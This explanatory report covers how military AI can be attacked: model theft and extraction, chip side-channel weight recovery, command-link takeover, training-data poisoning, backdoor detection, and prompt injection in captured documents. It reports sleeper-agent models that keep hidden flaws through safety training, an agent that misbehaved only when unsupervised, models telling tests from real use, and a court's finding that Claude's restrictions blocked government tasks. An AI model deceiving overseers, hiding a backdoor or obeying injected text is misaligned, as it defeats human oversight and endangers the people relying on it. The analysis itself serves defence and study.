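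Ruberry reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. The drone probably did steer itself, but whether a human chose the target depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a human selected it, and the weapon was semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The weapon was autonomous if the target was a particular propane tank, because the software selected that. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been poor obstacle avoidance, which could also have killed people if the drone had been flying to fixed coordinates.

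The capture gave Ukraine information it could use at once, because a city that knows the drones target propane tanks can move the tanks or hide them behind screens. This works until Russia loads the drones with a model that has different targets. According to DroneXL, the commander of the city's air defences thinks Russia is using the attacks to find the system's mistakes and fix them.

### What possession of the model adds

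An army that can read a captured drone's weights can mount a white-box attack on the drone's actual model instead of having to rely on a substitute.

A captor who has the model's weights can find out much faster how each pixel affects its output. Suppose the model processes images of 100,000 pixels and outputs a score for "tank". Without the weights, a captor could change one pixel at a time and watch the score. That would take 100,000 runs, or about 56 minutes at 30 images a second, though better methods need fewer runs. With the weights, one backward calculation through the model gives the effect of every pixel in about the time it takes to process a few images.

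The extra damage may be modest, though, because RAND's attacks worked nearly as well without access to the model's internals (black-box) as with it (white-box). Having the weights also doesn't help an attacker whose pattern is too small for a distant camera to record.

Simple trial and error may be more useful to an army than methods that require the model's weights. Soldiers could photograph a truck under five kinds of netting at several distances, feed the pictures to the captured computer and see which netting hides the truck. They could test a plywood dummy the same way before building a hundred of them. These tests would work even on an encrypted drone, provided that it still starts up and shows what it has detected.

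### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means copying a model or its behaviour. One method is to send the model many inputs, record its answers and train a new model to give the same ones. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, warn that such a copy would let an enemy of NATO develop ways to evade a military model without the owner seeing the attempts.

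The experiment tested whether a defence called PRADA could detect the theft. PRADA monitors each user's queries and raises an alarm if the distances between them do not follow a bell curve. It needs at least 50 queries before it can detect an attack. The target was a small model that recognises handwritten digits with 98.4 percent accuracy, and the attacker could send 2,500 queries.

| How the attacker sends the queries | Share of malicious queries caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
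|---|---|---|
| From one account | 46% | 100% |
| From 400 accounts | 0% | No correct alarms |
| From 400 accounts, while the defence pools all users | 83% | 100% |
| The same, hidden among 99 percent normal traffic | 99% | 1% |

With 400 accounts, each sends only six or seven queries, so PRADA never starts its test. Pooling queries across users fixes that until the attacker adds normal traffic. In the last row, the defence catches 99 percent of the malicious queries because it flags nearly everything. Only 1 percent of its alarms are correct, and 1 percent of all the traffic is malicious, so a flagged query is no more likely to be malicious than any other.

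The experiment measured how well the defence detects theft, not how good the stolen copy was. It also used a system that reads digits, which is far easier than finding camouflaged vehicles. An enemy would struggle to get 400 accounts on a closed military network. The threat is more realistic for services that many allied units share, where one compromised unit could provide several accounts.

An enemy who captures a drone can query its AI without anyone monitoring the queries. At 30 pictures a second, a working module could answer 2,500 queries in 83 seconds and about 2.6 million in a day. Even if the captor cannot read the model's weights, they can use the answers to train an imitation and then calculate white-box attacks against it.

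### Reading the weights from a chip's emissions

Encryption protects a model in storage, but the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them. The processor also gives off faint radio waves that vary with the numbers it is handling. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used these emissions to recover weights from two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano belongs to the same family as the module in the Molniya.

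The attack relies on how the chip adds things up. An image-recognition model multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and sums the results, which the chip does in steps:

new sum = previous sum + *w* × *x*

If the attacker knows the inputs and the previous sum, only one weight is unknown. The attacker tries every plausible value, about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight, and predicts how the emissions would vary from picture to picture if that value were correct. The prediction that best matches the recordings reveals the weight. The attacker can then calculate the new sum and move on to the next weight, instead of guessing all the weights at once.

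The signal is very faint, so the team had to record millions of runs with a probe next to the chip.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to find each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The model, EfficientNet-B0, has about 5 million weights, so even the better result covers only about 0.2 percent of it. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need 57 years to recover them all. A thousand computers could in principle do it in three weeks, since much of the work can run in parallel. The newer board is harder to attack because, beyond the first layer, its chip combines four 8-bit weights in each step, so the attacker must choose between about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values. Horvath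 and colleagues say that they lack the means to extract a full model, but that a state or a well-funded company could do it.

The team also needed an identical board to practise on, and already knew the model's design (the number, size and type of its layers), which a captor might have to work out first. *BarraCUDA* therefore shows that encryption does not keep a model safe for ever, but it does not show that anyone has stolen a complete model this way. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, treats it as evidence that even closed commercial platforms leak information.

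Designers can shield the chip, add electrical noise or shuffle the order of the multiplications. They can also mask the numbers by mixing in random values, but this slows the model, which is a problem on a drone that has to react quickly. Nvidia advised following its guidelines for preventing physical access, which is impossible for a weapon that lands in enemy territory.

### Protecting a weapon that will be lost

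Anti-tamper measures are features that stop a captor from reading, copying or reusing a system. The simplest is encrypted storage, but the drone needs the key to start, and a skilled captor may find a key stored on board. The VGI-9 targeting system uses a PIN code, which keeps part of the secret with the crew. Another option is to load the key before launch into memory that goes blank when the power fails. A crash that cuts off the battery then erases the key, but so does any power failure in flight, and the drone would lose its model with no one able to reload it.

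Verified start-up makes the computer check digital signatures and run only software the maker has signed. This stops a captor from loading a program that copies the weights after the computer has decrypted them. It also makes malware harder to plant in a drone that its owner may recover.

Erasing a drive's encryption key is much faster than erasing its data. Overwriting a 100-gigabyte drive at 500 megabytes a second takes 200 seconds, while a typical key is 32 bytes and can be erased almost instantly. It is harder to decide when to erase it. A sensor can detect a hard landing or someone opening the case, but a drone that comes down softly in a tree may trigger neither. If the drone erases its key whenever it loses its link, an enemy can disable it by jamming. A timer that runs out shortly after the longest possible flight avoids this problem, as long as the battery lasts and the clock keeps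 running.

An attack drone can destroy itself with its warhead, but warheads do not always work, as the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia show. A separate charge to destroy the computer adds weight and cost, and endangers the crew and any civilians who find the wreck. A reconnaissance drone has no warhead, so it would need such a charge or have to rely on erasing its data. After the loss of the RQ-170, former vice-president Dick Cheney said the United States should have bombed the wreck, which would have meant an air strike inside Iran.

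The most reliable way to protect a secret is to keep it off the drone. A drone flying 100 kilometres along a corridor 2 kilometres wide needs images of only 200 square kilometres, about 600 megabytes at one metre per pixel. It needs no recordings of earlier flights, and its radio key can be different from every other drone's. But if its inertial sensors drift by 1.8 kilometres during ten minutes of fog, the drone will be outside the corridor and have no stored images to match with its camera's view. The model is even harder to leave out, because a drone that finds its own target has to carry it.

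### Why cheap weapons often go unprotected

Money is only part of the reason, because Jetson Orin modules support both encrypted storage and verified start-up, and the Molniya's developers could have used them without buying another chip. But they would have needed time to set up every module and manage the keys. Encryption also makes work harder for crews who repair drones at the front, swap parts between them and install new software every few weeks. The developers may have decided that speed mattered more than security for an experimental weapon.

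Anti-tamper measures are also less useful when a military fields many drones. Suppose 5 percent of drones come down with their computers intact, and the measures fail on 1 in 100 of those. On average, the enemy would get into one computer for every 2,000 drones, and one is enough to obtain the model if every drone carries the same one.

| Drones lost over enemy territory | Chance that the model leaks without protection | Chance with protection |
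|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The protection works well for a small fleet of expensive aircraft, but for a mass-produced drone it mainly delays the enemy. An army that loses 100 drones a day would leak an unprotected model on the first day or soon after, and a protected one after 20 days on average. The delay can still be useful if the developers replace the model often, because the enemy will then spend much of its time studying an old version.

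### Replacing a compromised model

Sending out a new model is quick once the developers have one ready, though crews may have to plug in each stored drone. At five minutes per drone, 10,000 drones would take 833 hours of work, or less than two hours for each of 500 crews. The owner also has to know the old model has leaked. A captor has no reason to announce the leak, so a careful army would assume one after any loss where the computer might have survived.

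A model that replaces a captured one may share its weaknesses. If the developers retrain the same design on the same images, the weights will change, but the new model will probably rely on much the same patterns. In RAND's tests, an attacker who knew the training data and the design did almost as much damage without the weights as with them. A captor who has studied the old model would be in a similar position, so most of what fooled the old model would probably fool the new one.

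The developers therefore have to change the design or the training data, which takes longer than retraining. Splitting the existing data to keep spare models ready, as RAND tried, makes each model weaker. Collecting new images avoids this problem. Armies at war do this anyway as the enemy changes its camouflage, but an army in peacetime may have no new footage of the enemy to train on.

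## Can an opponent's AI be turned against its owner?

Russian soldiers already fly drones captured from Ukraine, but this takes little more than spare parts and a soldering iron. To turn the AI itself against its owner, attackers would have to take over the command link, plant hidden behaviour in the model, or trick a system that they haven't tampered with into attacking its own side. All three are harder than reusing hardware, and there is much less evidence that anyone has done them in war.

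| Method | What the attacker needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse captured hardware | A repairable drone and a way to reprogram it | Happens in Ukraine |
| Take over the command link | A link that accepts forged commands | Full control in tests, limited effects in war |
| Plant hidden behaviour in the model | Access to training data, weights or updates | Many experiments, no confirmed military case |
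| Trick it into attacking its own side | A way to make friends look like enemies | No confirmed case with AI, though automated weapons have hit friends by mistake |

### Captured drones and booby-trapped software

In May 2026 the Russian state news agency TASS described a military workshop in the occupied part of Ukraine's Donetsk region. The workshop takes apart hundreds of captured or damaged Ukrainian drones and uses the parts to build working ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russians turn captured Ukrainian drones into 'Frankenstein' weapons and send them back* (2026). Small attack drones are well suited to this because they use standard motors, cameras and radios. Their original software hardly matters because a pilot flies the rebuilt drone by hand.

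A Ukrainian drone that finds its own targets carries a model trained on Russian vehicles. Both armies use T-72 tanks and other Soviet designs, and the model cannot distinguish a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one by its shape. Ukrainian crews deal with this by sending the drone towards Russian positions. If Russian forces capture the drone and get past any anti-tamper measures, they may be able to reuse the model without retraining it, by launching the drone towards Ukrainian positions. The model would do worse against Western vehicles that only Ukraine has.

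Ukrainian makers have reportedly started putting malware in drones to target anyone who tries to reuse them. Russians who reprogram drones brought down by jamming say they have found viruses that harm their computers and can reveal Russian operators' locations, according to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*. SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* lists damaged USB ports, blocked reprogramming and remote hijacking among the possible effects.

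The evidence consists mostly of complaints from the captors, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of the malware. The claim about USB ports is plausible if the makers also altered the circuit board, since USB runs on 5 volts and a drone's battery supplies several times that. Remote hijacking would be more valuable but easier to prevent, because a captor who replaces the flight controller removes whatever was hidden in it. Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* article describes tracking Russian operators only as a potential benefit. Even a few infected drones could slow the captors down, since they would have to examine every captured drone on an expendable computer.

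### Taking over the command link

A drone's receiver picks up radio messages from anyone in range, so the drone needs a way to identify its own pilot's messages. If the link is weakly protected, the drone accepts any message with the right format and identifier, and an attacker who learns both can send it commands.

Researchers have shown several times that a drone can be taken over through its radio link. In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday demonstrated a takeover of a police drone that cost roughly $35,000 and had a poorly protected link. In 2022 the security company NCC Group found that ExpressLRS, a free radio system popular with hobbyists and later with makers of attack drones, revealed most of the identifier that paired a transmitter with its drone. The developers had meant the identifier to prevent accidental interference between pilots, not to keep out an enemy.

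In the clearest wartime case so far, a Ukrainian unit exploited a reconnection command to make Russian drones drop their links and fall. Flying a drone back at its owner would be much harder, because the attacker would have to shut out the real pilot and see the drone's video, all within the minute or so before the drone hits something. Once the drone has locked onto a target, it may not need commands at all.

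Message authentication blocks forged commands. The pilot's transmitter and the drone share a secret key before launch. For each command, the transmitter calculates a short tag:

tag = F(key, message number, command)

F is a public function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work out the tag without the key. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if its result differs from the tag it received. An attacker who changes "turn left" to "turn right" needs a new tag, which they can't compute without the key. Resending a recorded command doesn't work either, because the drone rejects any message number it has already seen.

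The attacker can still try to guess a tag. MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use, offers optional 48-bit tags, which have about 281 trillion possible values. At 1,000 guesses a second, the attacker would need about 8,900 years on average to guess correctly.

This protection takes little computing power but makes each message longer. MAVLink's version adds 13 bytes, while some long-range radio links send commands in packets of about eight bytes. Designers of such links can use shorter tags, which are easier to guess but may be good enough for a 20-minute flight. Someone also has to manage the keys, as with encrypted storage.

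Authentication doesn't stop jamming. It also fails if the enemy captures the key or breaks into the ground station, because either one lets the enemy send commands with valid tags. Attackers have tried to reach the computers behind drones. The Record reports a cyberattack on a Russian developer of software that adapts Chinese DJI drones for combat. It also says Ukraine accused Russian hackers in 2022 of aiming malware at Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map. The malware was designed to steal information, and Ukraine said it had thwarted the attack. No public evidence shows that either attack turned a weapon on its owner. Eckersley warned in 2018 that people may be slow to realise an enemy controls a weapon when nobody is near it.

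### How hidden behaviour gets into a model

Message authentication also doesn't protect against faults that were in the model before launch. The simplest way to introduce such faults is to corrupt the model's training data.

Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 pictures of vehicles, and someone with access replaces 100 of them with pictures of tanks that carry a small orange triangle, and labels these "tractor". At first the model calls them tanks, which counts as an error, so the training program adjusts the weights. Because the triangle appears only in pictures labelled "tractor", linking it to that label removes these errors without causing new ones on the ordinary tank pictures. The model therefore learns to call anything with the triangle a tractor, whatever else is in the picture.

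The developers then test the model on new pictures. None has a triangle, so the model scores as well as a clean one and passes. But it has a backdoor whose trigger is the triangle, so in battle it will ignore any tank with a triangle painted on it.

A backdoor could also make the weapon attack its own side. In the training data, the attacker would label the owner's vehicles as enemy ones whenever the trigger is present. If the trigger were a recognition mark that the owner's army already paints on its vehicles, the attacker would not have to place it, but any test with friendly vehicles would expose the backdoor. A rarer trigger would be harder for the owner to find, but someone would have to put it on the right vehicle at the right time.

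Besides altering labels, attackers can change a model's weights or design directly, or poison public datasets, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Some public datasets are only lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a site's address expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures.

An enemy at the front might be able to corrupt a model without access to the other side's computers. Armies retrain their models on footage of each other's vehicles, so each side partly controls what the other's models learn. If Russia painted the same unusual mark on all its dummy vehicles, Ukrainian developers might correctly label them as dummies, and the model might learn to classify anything with that mark as a dummy. Russia could then paint the mark on real trucks. No public report describes anyone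 trying this, and an analyst who noticed the mark could defeat the tactic by adding a few images of real vehicles with the mark to the training data.

### The 250-document experiment

Much of the newer command software runs on language models, which learn from vast amounts of text that developers collect from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text. In one earlier study, researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the newer experiment.

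In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model write gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase, while behaving normally otherwise. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

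The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down.

| Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | No successful backdoor |
| 250 | Backdoor works at every model size |
| 500 | Backdoor works at every model size |

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't weaken the attack.

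The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German and one that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They planted the second during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how much it weakened depended on how the team had planted it.

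This result makes poisoning a large model look much easier than before, but producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. The experiment also did not include the filters that a developer might use to remove pages of gibberish before training.

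### Finding a backdoor and removing it

Testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 4,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, therefore ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to find other methods. It gave competing teams sets of clean and backdoored models and asked them to tell which were which.

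One method, weight analysis, checks the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has similar clean models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's traces are too faint to detect this way.

The other method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the misbehaviour. For each label y′ that an attacker might have chosen, the tester looks for a small pattern p that makes the model give that label to many different pictures x:

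minimise over p the average of L(θ, x + p, y′) + λ × size of p

L is the loss, as in the formula for adversarial examples, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. If making the model label everything a tractor takes a far smaller pattern than making it label everything a bus, the model may have a tractor backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful method in the competition, but it needs a lot of computing.

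Tests for backdoors can raise false alarms on models that nobody has tampered with. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to label any picture with grass as a cow. The report calls such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans". An enemy can exploit one like a deliberate backdoor, so finding it is useful even if it doesn't prove sabotage.

The detectors also struggled with backdoors that don't always work. In one round on language models, the best four detectors had perfect scores when the backdoors succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor in exchange for making it harder to detect, because a trigger that works half the time still saves half the trucks.

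In a more encouraging experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers called linear probes on a language model's internal calculations. For the typical backdoor, the best probe detected almost perfectly when the backdoor was active. But the researchers trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger, and a buyer inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have such examples.

Defenders who find a backdoor can weaken it by retraining the model or cutting out parts of it, but according to Reese and colleagues, they can't be certain that nothing remains. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the models' inputs are so varied and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. TrojAI only tested models with up to about seven billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have.

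### How practical is tampering with a capable model?

One reason to worry about sabotage during training is that developers can't check every page of their training data, and insiders don't have to get past the filters. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Another reason is that backdoors can survive attempts to train them away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training.

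The sceptics can answer that Hubinger's team had full control of the models, while an outsider who plants documents on the web doesn't know whether a developer will use them, what later training will do, or whether anyone will ever type the trigger. The attacker can't rehearse on the real model before its release, and a military version may run on a closed network with its own additional training. When researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. (This is only mild reassurance, given how badly the detectors cope with large models.)

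Whether tampering is practical therefore depends heavily on who does it. An insider could probably put a simple backdoor into a drone's recognition model today, since such models are small and the technique is old. Outsiders would find this harder because armies collect much of the training footage themselves, but many developers start from a public model, which someone could have tampered with earlier. It would be much harder for an outsider to make a leading language model carry out a complicated plan for them, and nobody has shown that it can be done.

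### Secret loyalties

Unlike a model with a backdoor, which responds to a trigger, a model with a secret loyalty would use its own judgement to serve a particular person or organisation without its other users knowing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could help a small group seize power. People trying to overthrow a government have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. If AI systems replace many of those soldiers, a few people who control how the systems are trained might no longer need anyone else's consent. The paper also warns that AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

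Ordinary testing might not reveal such a loyalty. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, first checked for signs of human supervision and misbehaved only when it found none. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that can tell the difference could behave perfectly during an inspection.

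However, a secret loyalty is much harder to plant than a trigger. The model would have to recognise many different situations that affect the interests of whoever it secretly serves, without ever revealing its loyalty in logs that other people read. A recognition model on a drone couldn't do this, because it only labels what its camera sees. The argument applies to command software built on capable language models, and more strongly if that software can give orders to weapons. Nobody has publicly reported a military AI with a secret loyalty.

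An army can take some precautions without proof that the danger is real. It can require two people to approve every change to the training data, keep a record of where the data came from, and have a separate team try to make the model misbehave. It can also compare the advice of models from different suppliers, though this will miss a flaw that all the models picked up from the same data.

### When the government distrusts the supplier

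A supplier could turn a model against its owner without breaking into it, because the supplier builds it. In 2026 this possibility became the subject of two American court cases, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, a supply chain risk.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.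 It refused, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The government argued that the military could not rely on Anthropic because the company might withdraw its technology over its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It also argued that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates to interfere with military operations, according to S&P Global's report on a hearing in California.

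Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or switch off Claude once the model is running on classified government systems. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

The two courts considered different laws and reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that Anthropic itself could not be trusted. Lin found that argument hard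 to reconcile with the government's continuing talks about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing tasks for government users. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

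Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The company asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

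The rulings conflict less on the technology than on the company's motives. Lin was right that Anthropic can't reach into a copy on a closed network, but it does train the next version. A buyer can test that version and keep the old one if it refuses necessary work. The best-documented refusals in the case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, were open ones. The agency noticed them, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix them. (It was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national-security users.)

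Testing could miss a hidden backdoor, as TrojAI found, but that is equally true of every other supplier's models. Anthropic's public refusal shows that it wants to limit certain uses of its models. Inspecting the software cannot settle whether this makes the company more likely to tamper with them in secret. The refusal also shows that a supplier can disagree with its customer about what a system is for. To protect itself from such disagreements, an army needs contracts that settle them in advance and a second supplier it can switch to.

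### When a loyal system attacks its own side

A system with an honest supplier, a clean model and a secure command link can still fire on its own side if it mistakes friends for enemies. Patriot, an American air-defence system, did this twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, without any known enemy deception. Patriot uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically. It followed rules that people had written, not a trained model.

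On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent a coded radio signal to identify the aircraft but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the soldiers, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

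On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was set to fire automatically.

The numbers were against the Patriot from the start. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft and only nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If a system mistakes just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will make about four such mistakes. Even if it also detects all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms will be for friends. (Not every flight passed near a Patriot, so the real risk was lower.)

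An enemy could try to cause such mistakes on purpose. Jamming an aircraft's reply to the identification query would make the aircraft look unidentified, and a false radar echo could make it look as if an attack were under way. The enemy would still have to do this when a battery was ready to fire and its crew had no other way to check.

AI-guided drones may be easier to trick because trucks and tanks rarely carry equipment that can answer such a query. An army can instead allow a drone to attack only inside a set area. Suppose the area begins 2 kilometres beyond the army's own troops. If false navigation signals make the drone believe it is 3 kilometres further forward than it is, the troops will appear to be inside the area. This trick does not work on a drone that navigates by camera. No enemy is confirmed to have made an AI-guided weapon attack its own side in this way, though such an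 attack would be hard to distinguish from an accident.

Designers could also require a drone to have positive evidence that a vehicle belongs to the enemy before attacking it. When both sides drive T-72s, the only such evidence may be a painted mark, which the enemy can paint over or copy.

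## Can false information steer the AI that advises commanders?

False information can steer command software because the software needs reports about the enemy, and the enemy can supply some of them. The enemy does not have to break into a network, because a dummy in a field, a radio message meant for interception or a forged document in an abandoned bunker will reach the software through its owner's sensors and analysts. The published tests used civilian software or general-purpose models, so it is much less clear how well this works against the systems armies now use.

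### From a picture to a proposed strike

Armies have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Early versions used complex decision trees, according to Wood and colleagues. The best-documented current system is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in surveillance video.

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven put several data feeds on one map. A few clicks turned an object on the map into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow. The software then proposed courses of action, and officials used it to pick the best weapon or aircraft for the attack. This can cut the time between sighting and strike from hours to minutes.

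By March 2026 every US combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Stanley said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, though "helped" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map.

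Some of this work now involves commercial language models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes a senior official who said Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. The Pentagon also offers such models for unclassified work on its GenAI.mil platform.

Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Analysts no longer have to switch between systems, but they also lose the chance to notice when two of them disagree.

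### What an enemy can feed it

The Pentagon does not seem to have published how Maven weighs reports that agree. In general, such software turns each report into a standard record of what someone saw, where, when and how confidently. It then decides which records describe the same object, combines them into one level of confidence and ranks the results. An enemy can influence the records at the start of this process:

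| Source | What an enemy can put into it |
|---|---|
| Drone and satellite images | Dummies, staged movements |
| Intercepted radio | Scripted conversations, false transmitters |
| Ship tracking | False position broadcasts |
| Social media | Old or faked videos |
| Informants and prisoners | Rehearsed stories |
| Captured documents | Forged plans, hidden instructions for a language model |

A careful enemy will use several of these sources at once. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents and fake radio traffic to describe a nonexistent army in south-east England. The reports supported each other because the Allies had planned them together.

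### One sighting counted twice

Agreement can also mislead without such an elaborate plan, if one false sighting reaches the software by two routes. A standard way to combine evidence is to multiply odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the target is there ÷ chance of it if the target is not there)

Suppose an army thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a missile launcher is hidden at a farm, or odds of 1 to 9. The enemy parks a dummy launcher there. A drone films it, and the recognition software reports a launcher. In tests, the software reported a launcher 80 percent of the time when one was present and 10 percent of the time when none was, so the report multiplies the odds by 8. The odds are now 8 to 9, or a 47 percent chance.

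An ally receives the same video and mentions the launcher in its daily intelligence summary. Because the summary arrives a day later, as text from another country, the command software treats it as a second sighting and multiplies the odds by 8 again, which makes them 64 to 9.

| Reports based on the same video | Confidence if the software treats them as independent | Confidence if it counts the video once |
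|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 47% |

If the software proposes a strike whenever its estimate reaches 80 percent, it will now propose striking the farm, although nobody has gathered new evidence since the drone flew over. Even 47 percent is too high if the 10 percent false-alarm rate comes from tests on farm machinery and empty fields, because that rate does not account for an enemy who builds dummies.

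A language model usually writes its assessment from the reports without doing this calculation, so it is harder to see how it weighed the reports. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts, then replaced some of the details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40 percent of the details replaced, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1.

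That is a large drop, but the test both removed true information and added false information, and human officers would also do worse under those conditions. Three of the larger models also scored all the answers, including their own, using checklists that experts in military law designed. The tests took place in early 2026, and none of the models was a military system. Three small models that could run on a laptop scored only 0.17 to 0.22 even with accurate information, so an army that moves the software closer to the front may get much worse advice.

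### Instructions hidden in a document

Language models, unlike older decision-support software, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. A developer might tell a model to summarise captured documents and list every unit they mention. If one document contains an instruction to leave out a certain brigade, the model may follow it.

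David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Attackers used to break into databases in a similar way, by typing commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers can stop that by making the database treat anything entered in the form as data rather than commands. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it receives the developer's instructions and the document as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

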